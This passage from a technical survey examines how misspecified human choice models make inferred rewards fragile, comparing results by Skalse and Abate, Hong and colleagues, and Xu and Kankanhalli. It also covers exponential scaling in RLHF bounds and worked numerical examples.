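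Suppose s = 1 and the customer's rewards for soup and sandwich are known to differ by at least 0.2. She then chooses soup at least 55% of the time if she prefers it, and at most 45% of the time if she prefers the sandwich. A departure of less than 10 percentage points cannot make one preference look exactly like the other. But if she prefers soup, such a departure could lower her soup share to 48%, which no allowed reward explains. A learner that picks the nearest allowed share would pick 45% and wrongly infer that she prefers the sandwich, so the safe limit for this learner is 5 points.

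Both bounds are necessary. Without the lower bound, the counterexample of eR and −eR applies again. If there is no upper bound, large rewards can saturate the choice probabilities, so different rewards can give nearly the same policy. For example, suppose the rewards for soup, sandwich and salad are 10, 0 and −10 in one case and 10, −10 and 0 in another. The customer chooses soup on more than 99.99% of days in both cases, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 0.5. Scaling up both sets of rewards brings the policies arbitrarily close together without changing this distance.

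Compactness guarantees that some safe δ exists but does not determine its size, which depends on how large the gaps are relative to the noise scale s. If s is 4 instead of 1, a minimum gap of 0.2 guarantees a share of only 51.2%, and the 10-point margin between the two preferences shrinks to 2.5 points. The learner therefore needs some information about the noise to use the bound.

The learner must also report only rewards in the allowed range, because it doesn't help that the true reward is in that range if the learner can still report one outside it. With this restriction, the guarantee can be probabilistic. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward belongs to some set with a probability of, say, 95%, and the learner looks for rewards in that set, robustness on the set gives a small error with at least the same probability. It is therefore enough to know that near-indifference is rare.

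### Giving up continuity at indifference

A choice model can also avoid the failure by being discontinuous at the zero reward. For example, a customer might choose her preferred lunch 73% of the time whether the gap in reward is 0.001 or 1,000. When soup goes from slightly worse to slightly better than the alternative, the rate at which she chooses it jumps from 27% to 73%. Her choices would have to depart from the model by at least 46 percentage points to make one preference look like the other.

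The same idea works with longer menus and tasks with many steps. We divide the ranking part of the reward by its length and apply the Boltzmann model to the result. All nonzero ranking parts then have length 1, so the compactness argument applies without any restriction on the original reward. A learner can recover the full ranking of policies from this model, and small departures from it cause only small STARC errors. The strong form of the fragility claim is therefore false under this measure of error.

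The model is hard to believe, however, because it implies that a person makes mistakes equally often whether the stakes are trivial or enormous, contrary to what Mosteller and Nogee found. Skalse and Abate also prove that a continuous choice model can ignore the scale of the reward only if it produces the same policy for every reward. In their proof, shrinking a reward towards zero does not change the policy, so by continuity the policy must be the one for the zero reward. A realistic continuous model must therefore respond to scale somewhere, and as a result opposite preferences produce similar policies when the rewards are near zero.

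### When a reversed ranking is costly

Near-indifference often means that little is at stake. In the earlier case, for example, the customer lost only 0.02 per lunch from a reversal. STARC gives such a reversal the maximum distance, but the plain distance that Hong and colleagues use is tiny.

The failure also requires the person to be nearly indifferent between *all* the options. Suppose the menu also has a salad, and the rewards are 5.02 for soup, 5 for the sandwich and 0 for the salad. If the learner swaps the rewards for soup and the sandwich, the STARC distance is only 0.003, because the customer's strong dislike of salad dominates the ranking part. The same swap gave a distance of 1 when soup and the sandwich were the only options. So a learner that collects choices across many options, some of which the person clearly prefers to others, is much further from Theorem 3's counterexample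 than one that studies a single close comparison.

But people can also look indifferent because a task is hard to judge. Suppose a patient compares two treatment plans that she has no training to assess. The better plan is worth 20 more to her, but her noise scale for such plans is 1,000, so she picks it only 50.5% of the time. If her choices depart from the model by one percentage point, perhaps because the worse plan has a more reassuring layout, she picks the better plan only 49.5% of the time. The learner then infers that she prefers the worse plan, and an assistant that acts on this inference leaves her 20 worse off.

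The lunch customer with a gap of 0.02 makes the same choices, so a learner that doesn't know the noise scale cannot tell the trivial reversal from the serious one. This is a good reason to use a measure that ignores scale, such as STARC, when nobody knows how hard the choices were, but not to treat every close comparison as dangerous.

### Errors that break noiseless models too

If smoothness were the main cause of fragility, rewards inferred with non-smooth models should be less fragile. Skalse and Abate's results allow this comparison, because the two also study cases where the learner uses the right kind of choice model but is wrong about the discount rate or how actions lead to outcomes.

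In their example for the discount rate, a walker can go straight from the start to the end or pass through a halfway point. Suppose her true reward is 5 for the direct route and 0 for each of the two steps of the detour. She discounts at 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. The learner could infer a reward of 5 for the direct route, 990 for the first step of the detour and −1,000 for the second. At the assumed discount rate, the detour is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner predicts exactly the behaviour that the true reward produces. At the walker's own discount rate, the detour is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10, so the learned reward favours the detour, although she prefers the direct route.

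The two large numbers come from potential shaping with x = 1,000 at the halfway point. They shift the value of the detour by x times the difference between the discount rates. A smaller difference does not prevent this shift, because x can be larger. With rates of 0.99 and 0.9899, an x of 100,000 again shifts the value by 10.

None of this depends on noise. A walker who always takes the best route goes straight to the end, and the learned reward predicts that too. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers both the noiseless model and the Boltzmann model. In any environment where actions make a difference, and for any error in the discount rate, neither model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This limit comes from two opposite rewards that produce the same behaviour at one of the discount rates. The distance between them is 1, so any reward the learner infers is at least 0.5 away from one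 of them.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate asked only whether the learned reward ranked policies exactly right. They supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but a year later they proved that it doesn't guarantee one.

An error about the environment's *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, has the same effect through redistribution. Suppose a gamble wins 51% of the time but the learner thinks it wins 50%. Adding 1,000 to the reward for winning and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for losing doesn't change the gamble's expected value at 50%, so the learner has no evidence against this change. At 51%, it raises the expected value by 20.

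Skalse and Abate also describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for the corresponding moves to the left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right. On a dry floor, where people always move in the direction they choose, the first reward makes it best to go right and the second makes it best to go left.

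The failure near indifference, shown by Theorem 3's counterexample, disappears if the true preferences are strong enough and the learner knows it. But Skalse and Abate point out that assumptions about the true reward alone do not remove the failures caused by a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics, because for every reward there is then a very different one that the learner cannot tell apart from it.

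Limiting both the learned reward and the true reward can help. In the three-situation example, if all rewards must lie between -10 and 10, potential shaping can change a step by at most 20. A discount error of 0.01 then shifts the value of the detour by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate consider stricter limits. If rewards may depend only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome, redistribution on its own is no longer possible. If only a single step in the whole environment can carry a reward, potential shaping is impossible too. However, it is difficult to know whether the person's true reward meets such a limit.

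### A wrong noise scale and a model without noise

A learner using the Boltzmann model can assume the wrong noise scale and still rank policies correctly. If it assumes twice the true noise scale, it infers reward gaps that are all twice as large, so the policies keep their order. Skalse and Abate prove that this also holds for tasks with many steps, and that a wrong noise scale is the only error under which the Boltzmann model always recovers the exact ranking.

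The noise scale may even depend on the person's reward as a whole, so that people with strong desires choose more carefully than others. But it must be the same for all of one person's choices, which rules out the uneven attention that put B above A in the earlier three-option example.

The noiseless model does worse. Skalse and Abate show that, unless there is only one situation with two actions, there is some error threshold below which the model is not robust to any misspecification. An environment with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many patterns of optimal behaviour, but infinitely many ways to rank policies. Some rewards that rank policies differently must therefore share the same optimal behaviour, so the learner cannot tell them apart even when its model of the person is exactly right.

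For example, one of the two customers values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 1 and 0. Both like A best, but the STARC distance between their rewards is 0.42. With three options, two rewards that share a favourite can be almost 0.87 apart.

The Boltzmann model also tolerates much more misspecification if the learner needs only the best policy and not the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies whenever the person takes her best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. Her choice probabilities can otherwise be almost anything. An annotator who answers 10% of questions at random still meets this condition. The noiseless model tolerates no misspecification, even when the learner needs only the best policy.

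## Why do near-certain preferences magnify small errors?

When a customer nearly always picks the same lunch, a small departure from the choice model is unlikely to make the learner rank the lunches wrongly, but it can make the learner badly misjudge how much more she likes one than the other. If she were nearly indifferent, a small departure could reverse the inferred preference.

### The slope of the inverse curve

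The formula that turns a share of choices into a gap, s · ln(p/(1 − p)), is the same as s · [ln p − ln(1 − p)]. Its derivative shows how fast the inferred gap moves when the share moves:

slope = s · [1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = s / (p(1 − p))

With s = 1, the slope takes these values.

| Share of soup choices | Inferred gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1,001 |

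The slope, written in terms of the gap instead of the share, is exp(gap) + 2 + exp(−gap). Once the gap is large, each additional unit multiplies the slope by about 2.7, so the error grows much faster than the gap.

The slope describes the effect of only very small errors. At a share of 0.999, lowering the share by 0.001 reduces the gap by 0.7, while raising it by 0.001 makes the gap infinite. Larger downward errors can erase most of a strong preference. In the earlier example, random answers lowered the share by only five percentage points, from 0.99995 to 0.95, but the learner that didn't account for them estimated a true gap of 10 as 2.9.

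### Why other link functions have the same problem

Any link function that covers gaps of every size has this problem. The probability can rise by at most 1 in total, so the function's average slope between a gap of 10 and a gap of 110 is at most 1/100, and this limit is lower over longer ranges. Where the function is nearly flat, its inverse is steep, because a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in the gap.

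Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, go a little further and state that the slope of every continuously differentiable link function tends to zero at both ends. This requires an extra assumption, for instance that the slope only falls once you are far enough out in either direction, because a curve could otherwise keep having steep but ever narrower steps. The logistic curve and Thurstone's bell-curve model both meet this assumption.

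Any choice model has this problem, even one with jumps. Suppose a model assigns a probability of choosing soup to each of the 101 gaps 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 300. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals of width 0.01, two of these probabilities must fall in the same interval, so two gaps at least 3 apart have probabilities within 0.01 of each other. A customer with one of these gaps could behave exactly as the model predicts for the other, and the learner's estimate of the gap would then be wrong by at least 3. The same argument works for any tolerance, with a longer list of gaps and narrower intervals.

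So the strong form of the fragility claim, which is false under the STARC distance, is true under the plain distance if rewards can be arbitrarily large and the learner sees only a fixed set of comparisons. It is false if rewards are bounded. For example, if gaps lie between −5 and 5, a learner could use a model whose choice probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range. An error of one percentage point in that probability would then shift the inferred gap by 0.1 across the whole range.

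### Predicting one preference from two others

Xu and Kankanhalli study how these errors spread to comparisons nobody has made. Suppose the customer has chosen between soup and salad, and between salad and a sandwich, but never between soup and the sandwich. The learner can add the two inferred gaps and convert the sum back into a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to multiplying odds. If she picks soup over salad 99% of the time and salad over the sandwich 2% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49. Their product is 99 to 49, so the model predicts she will pick soup over the sandwich 67% of the time.

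They call the predicted probability *M-sensitive* to one of the others if it changes more than M times as fast. For the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of change with respect to the first probability works out as

p₃(1 − p₃) / [p₁(1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the probability of soup over salad and p₃ is the predicted probability of soup over the sandwich. The inverse curve stretches a slip in p₁, and the forward curve then shrinks it again. If p₃ is close to 0 or 1 as well, the two effects largely cancel. The trouble comes when two strong preferences nearly offset each other, as they do when the learner compares two good lunches by way of a bad one. In this example the rate is 22.

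Xu and Kankanhalli give an example with the same starting numbers. Two training runs on the same data end up with slightly different values for the first preference, 0.9801 and 0.9999, while the second stays at 0.02. In the first run the odds are 49.25 × 1/49, which gives a third preference of 0.50. In the second they are 9,999 × 1/49, or about 204 to 1, which gives 0.995 by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 0.96 here and 0.95 in a later passage. A difference of two percentage points on a comparison in the data therefore becomes a difference of 49 points on a comparison outside it.

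Their Theorem 1 extends this to every model whose probabilities depend only on the reward gap, through a symmetric, continuously differentiable link function that rises from 0 to 1. The proof shows that for any M, once the first preference is close enough to certainty, the prediction is M-sensitive to it at some value of the second preference.

How much this matters depends on how often comparisons fall in the sensitive region. If we plot the two known probabilities as a point in a square, the Bradley-Terry prediction is more than 2-sensitive to the first probability in 7.4% of the square and more than 10-sensitive in 0.3%. But real comparisons aren't spread evenly over the square. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the annotator's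 chosen answer in 21% of pairs, while a smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%. Nvidia's model also assigned the chosen answer a probability below 0.05 in 14% of pairs, so much of its certainty did not come from these annotators.

They also show a reversal in Nvidia's model. When a user asks about poisoning someone, the model prefers a reply that asks why over a long, harmful answer, with a probability of 0.9993. Adding a sentence of reluctance to the good reply lowers this to 0.9820. Against a shorter bad answer, the same edit lowers the good reply's probability from 0.95 to 0.44. The edit cut the reply's score by 3.3, so the reversal came from a large change rather than a magnified small error. Against the long answer, the probability was so close to 1 that a developer who checked only that comparison would have seen a drop of less than two percentage points.

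Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained chatbots behave this way by training Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No example compared the first with the third, yet small changes in the data could swing the chatbot's preference between them from near 0 to near 1. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, this preference changed more gradually. Some jumps occurred outside the regions the theory marks as sensitive, which the researchers attributed to the chatbot's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

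Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more options instead of comparing two. The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, in which the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. They prove that this model's sensitive region is always smaller than the Bradley-Terry model's. For M = 2, it takes up at most 4.2% of the square instead of 7.4%. However, this result concerns the probability of a complete ranking, which is only one of six possible outcomes when there are three options. The gap between two options is still the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a ranking and that of the same ranking with its last two options swapped. If one of the two orders almost never occurs, small errors change the inferred gap as much as before.

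### Guarantees that grow exponentially with the reward range

The same slope determines how many direct comparisons a learner needs to estimate a gap to a given accuracy, so the number grows exponentially with the gap. A guarantee for every reward in some range usually has to allow for the flattest part of the link function, so the bound grows exponentially with the range.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from online training, in which a chatbot writes new answers as it learns and people compare them. After T rounds, the paper's bound on how far the chatbot falls short of the best attainable performance is proportional to exp(2R)/√T, where R is the range of the rewards. If R is 5, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of T, offsetting that factor takes about 485 million times as many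 comparisons. Xie and colleagues call this exponential dependence on R "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model".

This magnification is intrinsic to comparing very unequal options, but a learner can often avoid such comparisons. Suppose soup is worth 10 more than plain crackers to the customer. Choosing between the two, she picks crackers about once in 22,000 lunches. If the learner underestimates her probability of choosing soup by one percentage point, it infers a gap of 4.6 instead of 10. Suppose instead that the menu has nine other lunches spaced evenly between the two, and the learner compares each lunch only with the next. Each of the ten gaps is 1, where the slope is about 5, so the same one-point error changes each inferred gap by about 0.05. Even if all ten errors are in the same direction, the total is off by only about 0.5.

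*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) proves a statistical version of this for maximum likelihood. With 100 options spread evenly over a range of 10, and comparisons only between options at most 10 places apart, an earlier bound on the squared error contains a factor of exp(20), again about 485 million, because that bound depends on the gap between the best and worst options. The paper's bound depends on the gaps between options that people compare, so the factor falls to exp(2), or about 7. Both bounds also get worse as comparisons become more local, because the chains of comparisons between distant options get longer.

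Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a similar idea to remove the exponential factor from online training. They trace the factor to how earlier proofs convert a bound on the learner's error about probabilities, which comparisons provide, into a bound on its error about rewards. The proofs divide by the slope of the link function, which may be as small as exp(−R).

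The division reflects a real difficulty when one of the two answers comes from a weak model. Suppose a weak answer is worth 0, a good one 8 and an excellent one 10. The good answer loses to the weak one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the excellent one about once in 22,000. Telling the good and excellent answers apart by comparing each with the weak one would take thousands of comparisons. The excellent answer beats the good one 88% of the time, so a few dozen direct comparisons are enough to notice the difference.

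Their algorithm therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, the chatbot trains to beat a fixed opponent model about as often as the best possible chatbot would, then becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even a weak opponent leads to some progress, because an answer that nearly always wins must be better by at least a certain amount. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough that most comparisons are between similar answers. Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

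The number of comparisons then grows with R⁷ instead of exponentially. Raising R from 5 to 10 multiplies this bound by 128, but multiplies the number of comparisons implied by Xie and colleagues' bound by about 485 million. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one chatbot against its own recent answers and another against the initial model's answers. The two beat the initial model about equally often, in 91% and 89% of comparisons, but the second stopped improving.

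Large gaps remain just as hard to measure, but the algorithm only has to find good answers, which doesn't require knowing how bad the bad ones are. The flat part of the curve is still a problem for methods that estimate the gaps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and calculate how uncertain each estimated gap is. Their margin of error contains the inverse of the curve's smallest slope, and this inverse grows exponentially with the largest possible gap.

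The proof also doesn't protect against misspecification. Chen and colleagues assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the true reward is among the candidates, so the only errors come from sampling and shrink as data accumulate. They leave other models of preference to future work. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise treats the failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption as a separate and less studied question. The assumption can fail because people's log-odds may not correspond to differences between any set of scores.

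Comparing similar answers probably helps somewhat even when the model is wrong, because a given error in probability then has the least effect on the inferred gap. But more comparisons won't remove a systematic error. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time, the learner will infer a gap of 0.08 in favour of length. An algorithm that replaces its opponent at every stage could add to this bias each time.

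### When every choice agrees

The slope is infinite when the share is exactly 1. As in the earlier case of soup on all 100 days, no finite gap fits best, so the learned gap depends on when training stops. With a single comparison at s = 1 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starting from zero reaches a gap of about 4.6 after 1,000 steps and 9.2 after 100,000.

Unanimous records are common even when preferences are moderate. If m people compare two answers and each prefers the first with probability p, the probability that they all agree is p^m + (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.8, this is 52% with three people and 11% with ten. It is always 100% with one person, which is the usual number in preference datasets. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) adds up this probability over all pairs to bound the risk that no finite fit exists.

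Other comparisons can keep the gap finite. If soup always beats the sandwich but sometimes loses to salad, and salad sometimes loses to the sandwich, then soup's lead over the sandwich can't grow forever without making those losses too improbable. Lester Ford proved the general condition in 1957, and Bong and Rinaldo restate it. A finite best fit exists only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in the first group has beaten one in the second. An option that has never lost violates this condition and gets an infinite score. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. It must be possible to get from any option to any other by following the arrows.

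Reward models for chatbots score answers from shared features, so an answer that has never lost doesn't automatically get an infinite score. But the same problem arises if the network is flexible enough to rank every pair in its training data correctly. Doubling all its scores then reduces the penalty on every pair, and doubling them again reduces it further. Statisticians call this *complete separation* in logistic regression, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects it to Ford's condition.

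Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to a chatbot. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this training. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

odds of A over B = (reference odds of A over B) · exp(gap/τ)

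Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39. With a strong penalty of τ = 10, the trained chatbot should choose A over B about 53% of the time. But if the data contain three comparisons and all favour A, the fitted gap is infinite. The chatbot should then never give B, however large τ is, even though the penalty is meant to prevent such extreme changes.

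The problem is milder when the data are less extreme. Because the training objective uses log-odds, raising the probability that people prefer an answer from 0.99 to 0.993 counts about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable and propose an objective that uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

They expect the problem to be worst in *direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that fits the chatbot to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In the older two-stage method, developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit unanimous comparisons and keeps the gaps between its scores finite. The penalty therefore stays effective, but the sizes of the gaps depend on how strongly the developers regularised the model and how long they trained it.

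## How much reward error follows from a slightly wrong model of the person?

A learner usually fits one reward to a long record of choices rather than to a single share of them, and departures from the choice model may add up or cancel out across that record. Hong and colleagues prove that a tiny departure can put the fitted reward far from the true one, but that the error stays in proportion to the departure if the log-likelihood curves sharply enough.

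### Measuring the error in the model

Maximum likelihood has a definite target even when the choice model is wrong. As the record grows, it settles on the reward whose predicted behaviour is closest to the person's real behaviour, as measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio between her real probability of a choice and the model's probability, averaged over the choices she makes. If she picks soup 71% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is

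0.71 · ln(0.71/0.73) + 0.29 · ln(0.29/0.27) = 0.001

If she picks soup 72% of the time, it is 0.00025. Halving the departure in probability divides the divergence by about four.

Hong and colleagues use the divergence to measure the model's error in two ways. Their worst-case measure is the largest divergence across all situations and all rewards the person might have. Their weighted measure uses only her true reward and averages the divergence over situations according to how often she is in them. A model that is wrong only in an emergency she almost never faces has a large worst-case error but a small weighted error. They measure reward error as the ordinary distance between reward parameters, the numbers that define the reward.

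### A person designed to mislead the learner

Theorem 2 in their paper concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Under this theorem, the reward error can be more than half the largest possible error even when the person differs from the model only at the recorded actions, and by an arbitrarily small amount on the worst-case measure.

Suppose the lunch customer now ladles out her own soup. Her reward depends on one number, her ideal amount, which lies between 0 and 1 litre. According to the model, the amounts she takes follow a bell curve around the ideal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 litres. The record contains only one lunch, at which she took 0.2 litres, so the learner infers an ideal of 0.2 litres.

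But suppose her ideal is really 0.9 litres. She follows the model except that once in 10,000 lunches she takes an amount within a window around 0.2 litres that is a ten-millionth of a litre wide. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is about 0.001, the same as in the 71% example. Inside the window, her probability density is about 1,000 per litre, while the bell curve never exceeds 2. If people have this habit only when their ideal is 0.9, a learner that accounted for it would infer 0.9 from the record. The learner that assumes the model is correct infers 0.2, an error of 0.7 litres out of a possible 1.

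The same can happen whatever reward the learner infers. Some other allowed reward is always at least half the largest possible distance from the inferred one, and we can imagine a person with that reward and a suitable habit.

The example works only because we designed the habit after seeing the record. A customer with this habit would almost never produce that record. Over many lunches she would take 0.9 litres on average, and the learner's estimate would be off by less than a ten-thousandth of a litre. Her behaviour is also far from smooth, since her probability density jumps by a factor of more than 200,000 at the edge of the window. The learner's model is smooth, but the same construction would work just as well against a model that wasn't. Theorem 2 is therefore weak evidence that smoothness causes fragility.

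### What curvature guarantees

Theorem 3 in the same paper excludes such habits by requiring *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. If both the person's real choice rule and the learner's model meet this condition, then on average

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

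where the model error is the weighted measure.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(r) be the average log-probability that the model gives to her choices if her reward is r. The learner picks the reward r′ where L is highest. Because L curves downward at a rate of at least c, it is lower at the true reward R\* than at r′ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. This drop can't exceed the KL divergence from her actual choice probabilities to the model's at R\*, because no model predicts her choices better on average than her own probabilities do. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times that KL divergence.

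This argument assumes that the learner's model is strongly log-concave and that data is unlimited, but the person's own choice rule can have any shape. With limited data, the bound can fail. If the customer followed the model exactly, the model error and the bound would both be zero, but after 100 lunches with a true gap of 1, the inferred gap would still typically be off by about 0.23. The last step of the published proof also treats a term as a KL divergence although it isn't one.

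For a single Bradley-Terry comparison with s = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. If the gap is known to lie between −B and B, c is the curvature at B. The table shows the bound for the annotator who answers 10% of comparisons at random, when the true gap is B.

| B | 2/c | Model error | Largest reward error the bound allows | Actual reward error |
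|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.071 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 0.30 | 115 | 7.1 |

The bound is close to the actual error at B = 2 but useless at B = 10, where it exceeds 20, the most that two gaps between −10 and 10 can differ. To guarantee a reward error below 0.5, the model error must be below 0.013 at B = 2 and below 0.000006 at B = 10. The factor 2/c grows exponentially with B for the same reason that the inverse curve becomes steep near certainty.

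These results count against the strong form of the fragility claim, at least for bounded rewards and the plain distance. The curvature p(1 − p) also determines how many comparisons a learner needs. Where choices respond strongly to the reward, the learner needs fewer comparisons and can tolerate a worse model of the person. If learnability caused fragility, a learner that needed fewer comparisons would tolerate less error in the model.

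The condition can fail when people plan ahead, as it does in the navigation task of Hong and colleagues. For example, suppose a customer is choosing between two streets. The left street has a soup stall and a sandwich stall, the right street has only a sandwich stall, and a sandwich is worth 1. She will buy the better lunch when she arrives, so the left street is worth 1 or the reward of soup, whichever is higher. If soup is worth less than 1, the two streets are worth the same and she goes left half the time, whether soup is worth 0.9 or −5. The log-probability of going left is therefore flat up to a soup reward of 1 and then rises, so it bends upward instead of downward. If soup is worth −5 but she goes left 50.1% of the time, the learner infers that soup is worth 1.004. The model error is about 0.000002, and the reward error is about 6.

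### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in gridworlds, small maps that a person crosses one square at a time, and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. They gave simulated people a known reward, added biases such as mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to actions, and measured how far the inferred reward was from the known one. In Lunar Lander, they also simulated people who were still learning to play. They then repeated the experiments with demonstrations by real people.

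The results agreed with the more hopeful theorem, in that better models of the person led to more accurate rewards. This is encouraging because tasks with planning don't have to meet the theorem's condition. But the results cover only a handful of natural biases, and others could still be dangerous. Testing on real people is also difficult because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have no independent access to a person's true reward. To infer it from what she does or says, they already need a model of her biases.

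People are often still learning what they like, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that previous attempts to model people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy. Suppose a new customer picks lunches at random for 50 days, until she knows what she likes, and then follows the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1 in favor of soup. Over 100 days she chooses soup about 61.5% of the time, and a learner that pools all the days infers a gap of 0.47.

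### Why Skalse and Abate reach the opposite verdict

Skalse and Abate conclude that inference is highly sensitive to misspecification. Their theorems are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because the two papers measure errors differently and make different assumptions.

Suppose the true gap is 0.02 and the customer picks soup 49.5% of the time instead of the predicted 50.5%. The model error is 0.0002 and 2/c is about 8, so the bound allows a reward error of 0.04. The learner infers a gap of −0.02, so its error is 0.04, the most the bound allows. This error is tiny in the plain distance, but the STARC distance is 1 because the ranking has reversed. The guarantee from curvature is strongest when the customer is nearly indifferent, which is also where the counterexample of Skalse and Abate lies.

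Skalse and Abate object to the plain distance because of such reversals. Hong and colleagues chose it because they could not bound regret without knowing the environment. A small plain error does imply a small STARC distance if the true preferences have a minimum size. When the ranking part of the true reward has length at least L, a plain error of e, much smaller than L, gives a STARC distance of at most about e/(2L).

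Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, when in most real cases many rewards fit equally well. This explains the sharpest apparent conflict between the papers. Hong and colleagues apply their bound to errors in the assumed environment dynamics and discount rate, and find that the reward error shrinks as these errors shrink. Skalse and Abate prove that no such error is small enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. But in their example of the walker and the detour, the number x at the halfway point could take any value without changing the predicted behaviour. The log-likelihood therefore doesn't change with x, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply.

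A learner can remove flat directions by restricting the rewards it considers. For example, it can fix the sandwich's reward at 0 and learn only the soup's. But the accuracy of its answer then depends on how accurate the restriction is.

The papers also differ in which cases they count. The weighted measure covers one person with one true reward, in the situations she actually visits. Skalse and Abate require the learner to succeed for every reward in the allowed set, so it fails if there is a single bad pair of rewards. They describe strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave "mostly unexamined". They also concede that their own measure is demanding, and that a weaker measure or a more probabilistic definition might give better guarantees.

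Later papers sometimes overlook these distinctions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues and earlier work by Skalse and Abate as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle, but omits the more hopeful half of Hong and colleagues' results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle position. It assumes that a person's behaviour, though wrong for her own reward, exactly fits some nearby reward. The learned reward then has a limited bias that more demonstrations cannot remove.

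### When the learner ignores a bias

These theorems assume small departures from the model, but a standard model may differ greatly from a real person. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and the illusion of control. They asked how much each one harms inference when the learner knows about it and when the learner assumes Boltzmann choices instead.

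A bias often helped the learner infer rewards when the learner knew about it. With the longest demonstrations, of 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting where the learner learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. In one grid with a hole in the ice, for example, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one and so reveals her preference.

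The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner inferred which of four rewards the driver had. The table shows the results when the learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. *Log loss* is −ln of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, averaged over cases, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among the four rewards gives 1.386. The other columns come from a second inference method. Similarity is 1 when the inferred and true rewards point in the same direction, and return measures how well a car does when it follows the inferred reward.

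| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, so the learner did little better than guessing. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. The most accurate learned reward did not give the highest return, which is another reason to say which error one is measuring.

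Ignoring a person's bias did much more harm than the bias itself. In the small random environments, a learner that ignored the data and guessed evenly among the 64 possible rewards would have a log loss of 4.16. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choices could do worse, because it could become confident in the wrong reward. For example, if it gave the true reward a probability of 0.1%, its log loss would be 6.9.

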